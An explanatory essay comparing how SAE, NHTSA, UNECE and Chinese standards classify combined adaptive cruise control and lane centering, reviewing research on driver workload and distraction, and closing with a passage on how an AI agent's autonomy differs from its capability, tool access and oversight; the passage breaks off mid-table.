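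A higher automation level does not necessarily mean more advanced technology. SAE International notes that Level 4 vehicles have run on enclosed courses for decades, as people movers and airport shuttles. A Level 3 feature that must handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The shuttle is at the higher level because it does not need a person to take over, even though it might be useless outside its track.

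The order also doesn't rank every pair of features, which the level numbers don't show. ACC and lane centering are both Level 1, but neither {longitudinal} nor {lateral} contains the other, so neither feature does more than the other in this sense. Adding level numbers doesn't make sense either, because the steps between levels differ in size. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 adds one kind of motion control, while going from Level 2 to Level 3 adds the whole job of watching and responding, along with the rest of the driving task.

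## Whether the features must be designed to work together

Under the union rule, the level depends on which functions the engaged features cover, not on whether engineers designed the ACC and the lane centering to work together. US regulators once used a test in which joint design mattered.

### The "in unison" test

NHTSA's 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* defines five levels of automation, numbered 0 to 4. At Level 1, "function-specific automation", a car may automate several functions, but they operate independently of each other and help with either steering or speed, not both. Level 2, "combined function automation", requires at least two primary controls "designed to work in unison" to relieve the driver of them, such as adaptive cruise control with lane centering. According to NHTSA, the main difference is that at Level 2, in the conditions the system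 is designed for, drivers can have their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals at the same time.

In defining Level 2, NHTSA must be counting steering as one control and speed as another. It lists the primary controls as brake, steering, throttle and motive power. If the brake and throttle counted separately, ACC would reach Level 2 by itself, because it coordinates both. But the policy gives ACC as an example of Level 1, and elsewhere it describes a choice between steering and braking/throttle control.

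NHTSA's physical test also gives different results from J3016. The 2013 policy classes conventional cruise control as a Level 1 function. If a carmaker designed it to work with hands-free lane centering, the driver's hands and feet would both be free, so the pair would seem to qualify as Level 2. SAE International puts the same pair at Level 1 because conventional cruise control does not respond to traffic. Conversely, a car that steers itself with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on but makes the driver keep a hand on the wheel would fail NHTSA's test, although J3016 puts it at Level 2.

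### Two features that fit neither definition

Suppose a carmaker buys adaptive cruise control from one supplier and hands-free lane centering from another, and a driver turns both on. The two features exchange no data, and nobody has tested them together.

| What the 2013 policy calls for | Does this pair meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Level 1: automated functions operate independently | Yes |
| Level 1: steering or speed, but not both | No |
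| Level 2: at least two primary controls automated | Yes |
| Level 2: functions designed to work in unison | No |
| Level 2: hands and feet off the controls together | Yes |

Two driver-assistance features that are engaged together but were not designed to work together do too much for Level 1 and do not meet Level 2's requirement of a common design. They do not qualify as Level 3 or 4 either, because the driver still has to watch the road.

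"In unison" seems to mean more than "at the same time", because the policy describes Level 1 functions as operating independently, and independent functions can also run at the same time. "Designed" also suggests that the carmaker did something before the driver turned the functions on. It could mean that the carmaker intended and tested the combination, or that the functions share information while they run, but NHTSA does not specify which.

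Tellis and colleagues avoided the problem in 2016 by allowing "one or more systems" to provide Level 2 automation. Under their wording, the untested pair reaches Level 2 as soon as both features are on.

A scheme about the driver's role should preferably not require Level 2 features to be designed to work together, because a pair that nobody has tested together needs at least as much supervision as an integrated system. If the scheme did require common design, the untested pair could be given a lower level, and drivers might think it needs less watching.

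Under the 2013 wording, a Level 2 label implied that somebody had designed the combination, which the newer wording does not imply. Tellis and colleagues address design separately, advising manufacturers to consider the whole driving task and design the system so that it and the driver, individually or together, perform all of it. A carmaker that ignores this advice has still built a Level 2 system, though a poor one.

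### What coordination adds

A bend in the road shows why the advice matters. To follow a curve of radius *r* at speed *v*, a car needs a sideways acceleration of:

*a* = *v*² / *r*

Suppose a driver has set ACC to 75 mph, or 33.5 meters per second, and is approaching a bend with a radius of 250 meters. The road ahead is empty, so a basic ACC feature holds that speed into the bend. The steering feature then has to produce about 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the manufacturer has limited it to 3 m/s², it cannot hold the lane, and the driver has to brake or steer even though neither feature has malfunctioned.

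At 3 m/s², the highest speed for this bend is the square root of 3 × 250, which is 27.4 meters per second, or about 61 mph. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car would have to start slowing a little over 90 meters before the bend. The speed control therefore needs advance information about the curve, from a camera or a map, as well as information about the steering's limits.

The limit of 3 m/s² comes from *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets requirements for cars that assist with steering and speed together. It is published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose regulations are used to approve new models in the European Union, Japan and many other members of its vehicle agreement. For passenger cars and light vans, the regulation ordinarily lets a carmaker specify at most 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration for lane keeping, and allows more only under extra conditions.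 It also requires that the system be able to adapt the car's speed to the curvature of the road to stay in the lane. A carmaker could not meet that requirement by putting a basic ACC feature next to a separate steering feature.

The features also need to be coordinated because braking and cornering use the same tire grip. Suppose the tires on a wet road can supply at most 4.9 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. One feature brakes at 3 m/s² while another corners at 4 m/s². Each demand is within the limit, but they act at right angles, so the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m/s². That is more than the tires can supply, and the car starts to slide. A coordinated system would have done most of its braking before the bend.

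### Feature interaction

Telephone engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. They used the term *feature interaction problem* for features that work correctly alone but malfunction together. For example, call waiting plays a tone when a second call reaches a busy line, while another feature forwards calls to a different number whenever the line is busy. If a customer has both, the exchange has conflicting instructions for the second call, and somebody has to decide which one it follows.

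Other interactions are harder to spot. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the house to a certain number, and a child calls a friend whose phone forwards to that number. Both features work as designed, but the call goes through because the blocking feature checks only the number the child dialed.

In February 2010, Toyota recalled more than 400,000 hybrids, including that year's Prius, to change the software of their antilock brakes. A hybrid slows down partly by running its electric motor as a generator and partly with ordinary hydraulic brakes. When a wheel began to slip on a bump or a patch of ice, the antilock system activated and the car shifted from motor braking to hydraulic braking. Drivers felt the braking slacken for a moment, and the car needed a longer distance to stop for the same pressure on the pedal. The problem came from how the two kinds of braking interacted. ACC and lane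 centering control speed and steering, which affect each other at least as closely, as the bend shows.

Testing each feature separately will not reliably find such faults, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten features make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testing the tools of AI agents involves the same difficulty.

UNECE partly addresses this by setting priorities in advance. An active assistance system may not switch off or suppress automatic emergency braking. If emergency braking has stopped the car, the system may not resume speed control until the driver acts. No other system may provide sustained steering and speed control at the same time, except for an emergency intervention. The carmaker must document how the car switches between its assistance systems and which one takes priority. It must also show the approval authority that it has assessed both the individual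 features and the whole system as installed in the car. If a fault disables one feature while the others keep working, the carmaker must state which ones can work independently.

These requirements apply only to cars that fall under the regulation, so it matters where regulators draw the line.

### The consumer groups' name

*Clearing the Confusion* uses the term Active Driving Assistance for the two features working at the same time, and does not require that they were designed to work together. Its names describe what systems do, and were meant for carmakers to use alongside their brand names rather than in place of them. My Car Does What applies the term to Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, some of which let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

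This suits drivers, because the list is written for them and the definition assigns duties only to them. They can see on the dashboard which features are on, but they can't tell whether the speed control accounts for the steering's limits.

### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA has since adopted SAE International's levels. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes. It gives Level 2 the same meaning as the April 2021 edition of J3016. The order's summary says a Level 2 system can control both steering and speed "simultaneously under some circumstances". It no longer includes the phrase "in unison" or an equivalent.

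Under the order's wording, simultaneous control of steering and speed is therefore enough for Level 2. But the order describes a Level 2 system as "a driver support feature", in the singular, so it leaves open, as J3016 does, whether a pair counts as one feature or two. A company could use this to argue that its cars had only two Level 1 features, but the argument would be weak because the order defines a Level 1 system as one that does not assist with both at once.

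The order's mailing list includes comma.ai, whose product comes close to the case of the two suppliers. The company sells a device that owners fit to their cars to add automated steering, and on some models the device leaves speed control to the car's original ACC. The company designed the steering to work with that ACC, but the carmaker did not design the ACC to work with the device. The listing doesn't show how NHTSA would classify such a pair, since on other models the device controls speed too. But for equipment makers, the order covers any car whose Level 2 system includes their hardware or software, even if they didn't build the whole system.

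The reporting duty begins at Level 2. A manufacturer has five days to report a crash on a public road if the Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and if any of the following happened:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed

The order doesn't cover cars with only Level 1 features. Companies with Level 3 to 5 systems have to report more crashes, including those in which a vehicle needed towing and many with only property damage. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

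The 30-second window matters because the level can change quickly. If lane centering switches off 20 seconds before a crash and ACC stays on, the car is at Level 1 at impact, but the manufacturer still has to report the crash if it meets the other conditions. An attempt to turn the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it.

It is less clear whether the order requires a report when only ACC was engaged in a car that also has lane centering. The duty to report depends on whether the Level 2 system was engaged, which suggests that ACC alone does not trigger it. But the definition of "engaged" refers to attempts to engage "an ADAS" (advanced driver assistance system), a term NHTSA also uses for Level 1 systems such as ACC. Excluding ACC alone fits the order's purpose better, though a cautious manufacturer might report anyway.

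### UN Regulation 171

The UN regulation comes closest to the 2013 idea. UNECE defines a driver control assistance system (DCAS) as hardware and software "collectively capable" of sustained assistance with both kinds of control. It treats a DCAS as Level 2 under J3016, or temporarily as Level 1 when the system provides only one kind of assistance.

Simultaneous control is not enough to bring a system under Regulation 171. The scope clause excludes automatic steering functions approved under an older steering regulation, No 79, "even when a system is exercising longitudinal control at the same time", unless the manufacturer declares the steering function to be part of a DCAS. If a driver uses ACC together with a basic lane-centering function approved under Regulation 79, the car is at Level 2 under J3016, but Regulation 171 applies only if the manufacturer has declared the lane-centering function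 to be part of a DCAS.

Under both the UN rules and the 2013 policy, it matters whether the maker presents the functions as one system. Under the UN rules, however, the maker's declaration affects only which regulation the car has to satisfy. The car is at Level 2 either way, so the UN rules avoid the gap in the 2013 policy.

A manufacturer with a simple pair of features has little reason to make the declaration and take on more requirements. It has more reason to do so for advanced functions, because UNECE wrote Regulation 171 partly to permit systems that go beyond the limits in Regulation 79. UNECE has also been making Regulation 171 harder to avoid. Its *UN R160*, a working document on crash data recorders, states that B2, D and E steering functions cannot get approval under Regulation 79 unless they belong to a DCAS that meets Regulation 171. B2 functions keep the vehicle in its lane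 for long periods without further input from the driver, while D and E functions propose lane changes or carry them out. The same document accepts that these functions can exist outside a DCAS and suggests that recorders should distinguish the two cases. WP.29, the UNECE forum that writes the regulations, records a further amendment in *UN R79* (2025), adopted by 39 votes to none, that requires vehicles with B2 or E functions to comply with Regulation 171. Neither list includes basic lane centering, so the exclusion still covers the most ordinary version of the pair.

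The duties for a DCAS are much heavier than those under the American reporting rule, and they apply before the car goes on sale. The car must have automatic emergency braking and either lane departure warning or lane departure prevention. The system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the original 2024 text, it must prompt a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds, and give a stronger warning within another three. If the driver still does not respond, it must begin bringing the car to a safe stop within ten seconds of that warning, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. When the driver switches the system off, the car may not fall back automatically to ACC or lane centering alone. The driver takes back steering and speed together, which avoids confusion about whether the car is still controlling one of them.

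UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025) is the Spanish text of the first set of amendments, which have been in force since September 26, 2025. It keeps both the exclusion and the sentence about dropping to Level 1. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports the adoption of a second set. In earlier discussions of that set, Norway's representative objected that more hands-off driving and more maneuvers started by the system might bring DCAS too close to automated driving, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

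### China's "combined driver assistance"

China's recommended national standard for driving automation levels, in force since March 1, 2022, calls Level 1 "partial driver assistance" and Level 2 "combined driver assistance", a name similar to NHTSA's "combined function automation". According to the Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026), in *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*, a Level 2 system continuously controls both steering and speed within its design conditions, and can detect and respond to some of the events relevant to each.

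Despite the name, this definition is closer to J3016 than to the 2013 policy. Like J3016, it refers to one system, but it has no separate condition that the functions be designed to work together. Two features controlling the car at the same time are enough if together they count as a system, but the definition does not specify whether they do. Level 2 adds few new duties. According to 天天值得买, the system must give up control immediately when the driver asks for it at both Level 1 and Level 2. The standard is only a recommendation.

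China is developing mandatory requirements separately. In September 2025 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft safety standard for combined driver assistance systems, took comments until mid-November, and planned to apply the standard from 2027. The draft would require carmakers to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The standard was not final in January 2026, when, according to UNECE, China's representative told a UN working party that the country was following Regulation 171 while developing its own standard. He also asked whether, before amending the UN regulation again, anyone had checked that its earlier versions were safe enough.

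The recommended standard could leave open how to classify a loosely matched pair of features, because no carmaker has to comply with it. Under a mandatory standard, that classification determines which cars need driver monitoring. If the final text covers only systems that a manufacturer presents as combined, a carmaker could avoid the requirement by selling ACC and lane centering as separate Level 1 features, even though its customers would use them together.

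## What combining the features does to the driver

A driver using ACC and lane centering together has the same formal duty to watch the road as a driver using only one, but she no longer has a continuous task to perform. With ACC alone, steering makes her look ahead, because the car soon drifts if she doesn't. With lane centering alone, she has to keep judging the gap to the car in front. With both on, she can look at her phone for ten seconds and the car will usually stay in its lane at a reasonable distance. Unless the car monitors her, she may not notice that she has stopped supervising until something happens that the system can't handle.

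When the driver engages the second feature, she goes from doing part of the driving and supervising the rest to only supervising. The union rule gives steering and speed equal weight and doesn't predict how drivers will behave. The second feature might just take a little more work off her, as the first did, or the two together might change her behavior more than they do separately.

To tell these apart, take any measure of the driver, such as her workload, and compare each condition with manual driving:

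surplus = (both − manual) − [(ACC − manual) + (steering − manual)]

If the surplus is zero, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If it has the same sign as those effects, the joint effect is larger than their sum. Calculating the surplus requires data from all four conditions, which few studies have.

### Workload in the simulator

Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, tested all four at the University of Southampton, when ACC was new and automated steering was still experimental. Thirty drivers with an average age of 25 sat in the front half of a Ford Orion, facing a computer monitor. They followed a car at 70 mph on a two-way road for ten minutes in each condition, in random order. The automated steering worked continuously, so it corresponds to lane centering.

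After each drive, the participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration, scored here from 0 to 100. During the drive, they could also compare pairs of rotated stick figures when they had time, and more correct answers indicated that they had more attention to spare.

| Condition | Workload rating | Correct answers |
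| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 63.3 | 106 |
| ACC | 61.4 | 114 |
| Automated steering | 35.4 | 179 |
| Both | 19.6 | 215 |

ACC alone made no statistically significant difference on either measure, while automated steering alone made a large one. ACC lowered the ratings by 1.9 points and automated steering lowered them by 27.9, which add up to 29.8. Both together lowered the ratings by 43.7 points, about 14 more than that sum. The side task gave a similar result. The number of answers rose by 8 with ACC, 73 with automated steering and 109 with both.

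This surplus is only suggestive, because Young and Stanton tested the conditions against each other in pairs and did not test the surplus itself. A ten-point drop near the top of a subjective scale may also mean something different from one near the bottom.

The surplus has a plausible explanation, though. Participants reported that with ACC on they felt forced along and unable to slow down for corners as they normally would. Young and Stanton suggest that ACC reduced workload on the straights but added to it in the bends. If so, automated steering removed the difficulty in the bends, and the added workload there no longer offset ACC's reduction on the straights. Part of the surplus would then come from ACC not accounting for curves, which also caused the problem in the earlier example of the 250-meter bend. A modern system that slows for curves might produce a smaller surplus.

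Two later simulator studies by Young and Stanton also found one. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) gives their workload scores as 57% for manual driving, 44% for ACC, 41% for automated steering and 12% for both. Using both features reduced workload by 45 points, more than the 29-point sum of their separate reductions. This time ACC also clearly reduced workload on its own. *Taking the load off* (Young and Stanton, 2004) discusses the same inconsistency between two earlier experiments. ACC significantly reduced workload in one and made no difference in the other, although both used the same simulator, the same side task and a similar drive.

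These results all come from one research group. A book chapter, *How low is too low?*, also describes a test of the four conditions with 30 participants, but they were probably the same drivers as in the 1997 experiment, so the chapter should not count as further confirmation.

Other research supports the overall drop in workload but does not settle whether there is a surplus. In 2014, de Winter and several co-authors reviewed studies of workload and situation awareness (a driver's grasp of what is happening around the car). Their review compared ACC with the combination and did not examine automated steering alone. In the 2016 paper, de Winter and colleagues summarize the literature as finding that ACC reduces workload and the combination reduces it further.

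Young and Stanton worried that low workload could itself be harmful. They proposed that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an easy task, so a driver with little to do has less attention available when a feature fails. Combining features would then give her more to take over in a failure and leave her less prepared to do it. Their 1997 experiment included no failures, so it could not test this.

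### What drivers do with spare attention

A driver with attention to spare could use it to watch the road more carefully or to do something else. Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) studied which drivers choose in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*. Forty-nine drivers took the same 45-minute trip on a simulated British motorway three times, in a University of Leeds simulator that physically moves. They could bring magazines, snacks, puzzles or makeup, and could watch a DVD.

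Everyone drove manually first. On the second drive, 25 of them had ACC and the other 24 had a system that steered continuously. On the third drive, everyone had both. The DVD was running for the following shares of each drive:

| Group | Manual | One feature | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC on the second drive | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Automated steering on the second drive | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

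ACC alone raised DVD use by 0.5 percentage points and automated steering alone raised it by 16.4, for a sum of 16.9. With both on, DVD use rose over manual driving by 42.1 points among drivers who had already let the car steer and by 19.6 points in the other group. Both increases exceed the sum of the separate effects, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

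The order of the drives makes this hard to interpret. Carsten and his co-authors fixed the order to see how experience with one feature carried over to the pair. By the third drive, the participants had already covered the same calm road twice, and the researchers had told them that the automation was completely reliable. Some of the extra DVD time may come from familiarity or boredom, and the design can't separate these from the effect of the second feature.

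Heart rate, which Carsten and colleagues used as a sign of driving effort, showed the opposite pattern in the same drivers, with a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. It fell by 5.4 beats per minute with ACC and by 7.1 with automated steering, a sum of 12.5. With both on, it was only 7.2 beats below manual driving in the ACC group and 6.2 in the steering group. A seated driver's heart rate can only fall so far, so one feature may already have produced most of the possible drop.

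The experiment gives firmer support to the idea that steering and speed control place unequal demands on the driver. Carsten and his team attribute the difference to how far ahead each task makes her look. To steer, she has to read the road in advance, and a small error soon takes the car out of its lane. On an open motorway, once she has chosen a speed, she only has to correct it occasionally. There was usually no car ahead in the simulation, so ACC spared her little work. The balance might be different in stop-and-go traffic.

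The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Forty-eight people each drove a simulator four times with one of four setups: no assistance, lane keeping assistance, a form of ACC, or ACC plus lane keeping assistance. After the first session, people in both ACC groups looked through the windshield more and around the inside of the car less than people without ACC, probably because they no longer had to keep checking the speedometer.

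But the lane keeping assistance in this study vibrated the seat when the car neared the edge of the lane, and steered only after the car had crossed the line. Because that help is momentary, ACC and lane keeping assistance together were only Level 1, and the driver was still steering. The study is good evidence that ACC can free a driver's eyes for the road while she still has to steer, but it doesn't test what happens when the car takes over the steering too.

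### Reacting to an emergency

Attention matters most when the driver has to act, but experiments disagree about how combining the features affects the driver's response. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a simulator study by Strand and others found that drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) with automatic steering were more likely to hit a braking car when the automation failed than drivers using ACC alone. De Winter and colleagues found the reverse.

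In the second of two experiments, 27 people, mostly students, drove through a simulated town for about six minutes in each of the four conditions. At one point the car ahead braked from 50 km/h to a standstill in two seconds, and the automation switched off.

| Condition | Average gap when the car ahead braked | Average time to brake | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 40 m | 1.53 s | 0 |
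| ACC | 23 m | 1.29 s | 5 |
| Automated steering | 41 m | 1.79 s | 0 |
| Both | 21 m | 1.01 s | 0 |

Drivers with both features on braked soonest and had no collisions, though they were following most closely. ACC alone shortened the braking time by 0.24 seconds and automated steering alone lengthened it by 0.26. Added together, those effects would nearly cancel out, but using both features shortened the braking time by half a second. The combination therefore appears to improve braking time much more than the separate effects would predict.

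Differences in following distance undermine this reading. Drivers who controlled their own speed stayed farther behind the vehicle ahead, so they could brake later. Five drivers in the steering condition were so far behind that they never braked. The manual condition also used a manual gearbox, while the other three used an automatic, so a comparison with manual driving includes the effect of changing gear.

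The drivers also knew they would have to step in. Events requiring it came about once every three minutes, far more often than on a real freeway. De Winter and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with rare events, perhaps one per session, found severe delays, especially when drivers were busy with something else. In one, the automation failed just before a curve while participants were working on a display in the car, and all of them ran off the road. Even in the short town drives, 17 of the 27 participants said that having both features on made them complacent or distracted.

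How easily drivers can see the problem also matters. In the first experiment, with 24 other participants, the car slowed for a red light as usual, but the automation switched off shortly before the junction and left the car rolling forward. Eight drivers ran a red light with steering and speed automated throughout, although this failure occurred at only two junctions. Four did so when driving the whole route manually. A braking car or a pedestrian is easy to notice, but a car that slows correctly and then fails to stop looks much like one that is working. This experiment had no condition with ACC alone, so it can't show whether combining the features made the problem worse than one feature would have.

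The Federal Highway Administration's study also included staged emergencies, in which a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck. More than 80% of the drivers hit the obstacle. In the first session, everyone with both kinds of assistance crashed, compared with 92% of those with none. In the last session, 67% of those with both crashed, compared with 75% of those with none. With about 12 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

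### Four weeks in a Volvo

Outside the simulator, the most useful evidence comes from trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month and filmed them. The car had ACC and Pilot Assist, which combines ACC with lane centering. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With ACC alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less.

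Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues reanalyzed the data from these ten drivers as group A in *Rinse and repeat* (2024) and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 140 hours on limited-access roads. They measured the time each driver spent on tasks that needed both the eyes and the hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming.

| Group and weeks | Manual | ACC | ACC with lane centering |
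| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% |

In the last two weeks, distraction in all three groups was 8 to 16 percentage points higher with both features on than with ACC alone. ACC alone had no consistent effect compared with manual driving. Distraction was 7 points lower in group A, 7 points higher in group B, and almost the same in group C.

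The surplus can't be calculated because the Volvo's lane centering works only when ACC is on, so the trial measures what lane centering adds to ACC. If lane centering alone would have raised distraction by 10 points, the two effects might simply add up.

Some of the percentages also rest on little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group C provides more data, with 18 hours of Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and about 8 in the last two. Its odds of distraction in the first two weeks were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, a statistically significant difference. In the last two weeks they were 1.34 times as high, which was not statistically significant. Group A's overall distraction in weeks 3 and 4 did not differ significantly from manual driving either.

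The drivers decided when to switch the features on, and they may have used Pilot Assist mostly on easy stretches of road, where they would be more inclined to pick up a phone anyway. The groups also differed. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between groups, the researchers changed group C's training to emphasize the features' benefits, and group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups.

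The clearest effect of adding lane centering was that drivers took their hands off the wheel more often. In weeks 3 and 4, group A drove with both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 0.6% of the time manually. Reagan's team estimates that the odds were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 88. IIHS's news article *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which IIHS later corrected because of errors in coding the video, describes the factor of 17 as an increase over the month. In the 2024 analysis, that factor compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during the same two weeks, and the increase over the month is just under tenfold.

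One apparent exception was a driver in group C who repeatedly took both hands off the wheel for more than 20 seconds at over 55 mph with lane centering off. The video showed that the driver, who still had to steer without lane centering, was using a leg.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues conclude in a September 2025 journal article, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that drivers pay less attention to the road with partial automation than without it. They also suggest that people who drive a lot on roads that suit the system may adapt to it almost at once. The driving took place between November 2016 and May 2019, in 2017 cars that checked for hands on the wheel but not for eyes on the road, so the results are better evidence about that generation of systems than about newer ones that monitor the driver's face or allow hands-free driving.

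### Level 1 drivers look away too

Drivers' attention can lapse with only one feature on. In a 1996 Southampton experiment that Young and Stanton describe, a third of the participants, who were steering the whole time, hit the car ahead when ACC failed to detect that it was braking. In an earlier Swedish study by Nilsson, drivers came up behind a stationary line of cars, and 80% of the collisions happened with ACC on. Nilsson attributed this to drivers' expectations of ACC and did not find that they were less alert.

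The field trials also provide some support. In group B, the odds of distraction during the last two weeks were twice as high with ACC alone as in manual driving, and group C had a smaller increase in its first two weeks. Another ten volunteers drove a Range Rover Evoque that had ACC but no lane centering. According to IIHS, they were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with ACC on, especially as they got used to the feature. This tendency did not extend to texting and similar phone use, which is known to raise crash risk. The 2021 paper leaves out the Evoque data because the researchers had not checked it in the same way as the Volvo data. *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2022) reports a four-week trial of ACC with ten drivers, probably the same group.

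This weakens the case for a sharp behavioral break between Levels 1 and 2. Drivers relax when a feature takes over one of their tasks, and some do so with ACC alone. Automating steering as well seems to affect them more than automating speed control, both in the simulators and in the Volvos. Drivers almost always add lane centering to ACC rather than the reverse, so they usually stop steering when they move from Level 1 to Level 2. Some of the apparent effect of combining two features may therefore be an effect of automated steering.

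### Monitoring the driver

The groups that wrote the definitions expected the change of role to cause problems. Tellis and colleagues warned in the 2016 CAMP report that supervising may come less naturally to drivers at Level 2 than at Level 1. In J3016, SAE International describes monitoring the user as mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3. It leaves out Level 1 because experience on the road had not revealed much misuse there. The ACC results above weaken that reason, although none shows misuse on the scale of group C's with Pilot Assist.

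If a car can detect that its driver has stopped supervising, it can restore some of the feedback she lost when she stopped steering. A warning after she has looked away for several seconds does roughly what the car's drifting used to do. But the car has to monitor the right thing, and a driver with one hand on the wheel can still be holding a phone in the other. In the Volvo trial, an update before group C began gave the hands-on-wheel warning a clearer picture, a change of color from amber to red, and more urgent sounds. With Pilot Assist on in the last two weeks, group C's drivers took their hands off the wheel for an average of 3.8 seconds at a time, compared with 11.1 seconds in group A, which had the older warning. Group C was nonetheless the most distracted of the three groups.

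Even the warning's effect on whether drivers held the wheel is uncertain, because group B also had the older warning and its drivers almost never let go. An update between groups A and B had made the automated steering drop out less often, and Volvo told the researchers that the updates let drivers steer more themselves before it dropped out. That could have encouraged drivers to keep holding the wheel regardless of the warning's design.

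Reagan and colleagues recommend reminders based on both the driver's eyes and hands, along with steering that the driver and the car share. UN Regulation 171 now requires cars to monitor both eyes and hands. The Volvo results support the need for such rules but can't show how well they work, since the cars had no eye monitoring. A direct test would compare drivers using the same pair of features with the monitoring on and off, and include a group using ACC alone.

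### Crashes

Distraction reduces overall safety only if it leads to more or worse crashes than the automation prevents. In its 2020 article, IIHS reported that ACC may have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, because it controls speed and following distance all the time. Neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centering.

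The lack of a measurable benefit has at least two possible explanations. Lane centering might do little to prevent crashes, or it might prevent some and cause others by encouraging drivers to look away. It is hard to tell from insurance claims which is right, because they usually show how a car was equipped, not which features were on. Reagan's team expects a given distraction to be less dangerous when the car is steering and controlling its speed, all else being equal. They add that nobody has demonstrated this, and that drivers may offset the benefit by becoming distracted more often.

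As of 2020, crash investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation that IIHS knew of. These cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is, because investigators don't study the trips on which lane centering kept an inattentive driver in the lane.

There was also little driving with both features to study. IIHS's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, estimated that only about 4% of registered US vehicles had both ACC and lane centering in 2022. The volunteers in the Volvo trial, who had both and knew researchers were studying their use, still drove manually more than 60% of the time on the roads best suited to the features. At that level of use, any increase or decrease in the overall crash rate would be small.

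NHTSA's crash reports are of limited help in comparing one feature with two, because they include no matching set of crashes from cars with ACC alone.

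## What counts as autonomy in an AI agent

Researchers can measure how far Level 2 drivers neglect their role because J3016 defines that role. AI agents have no agreed equivalent of J3016. People may call an agent more autonomous because it runs on a better model, has a new tool, no longer asks before each step, or produces work that nobody reads. These changes can happen independently, and not all of them raise autonomy in the sense used so far, which is how much of a task the agent carries out without a person acting or deciding.

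### Four things that can change separately

Suppose the caterer's agent has to ask before sending each email, as she first set it up to do, and on Fridays she reads what it has sent. Each row after the first changes one thing in this arrangement.

| | What the model can do | What the agent has access to | What it does without asking | Who checks the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Write in English | Folder, email | Reads invoices, saves the list | The caterer |
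| Better model | Write in English and Spanish | Same | Same | Same |
| New tool | Same | Folder, email, text messages | Same | Same |
| Approval dropped | Same | Same | Also sends email | Same |
| New checker | Same | Same | Same | Her bookkeeper |

The new tool changes only the access column because the agent has to ask before each text, as it does for email.

People often use "permission" for both middle columns. The agent had access to the email account from the first day, but could send a message only after the caterer approved it. When she dropped that requirement, the agent's access stayed the same. The third column also depends on the model's behavior, since an agent may stop to ask which of two customers named Martin owes the money even though no rule requires it to.

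Dropping the approval clearly raises autonomy under the working definition, because the caterer no longer decides whether each email goes out. Changing the Friday checker doesn't, because the agent has finished by then. The new tool is harder to classify. The caterer used to type texts to customers who ignored her emails. The agent now does that work, but she still approves each text before it goes out. If she let the agent text customers without her approval, the same tool would raise its autonomy.

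### Scales based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same agent handling the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model, computer and four tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing) are the same at every level.

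| Level | The user's role | How the agent handles the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
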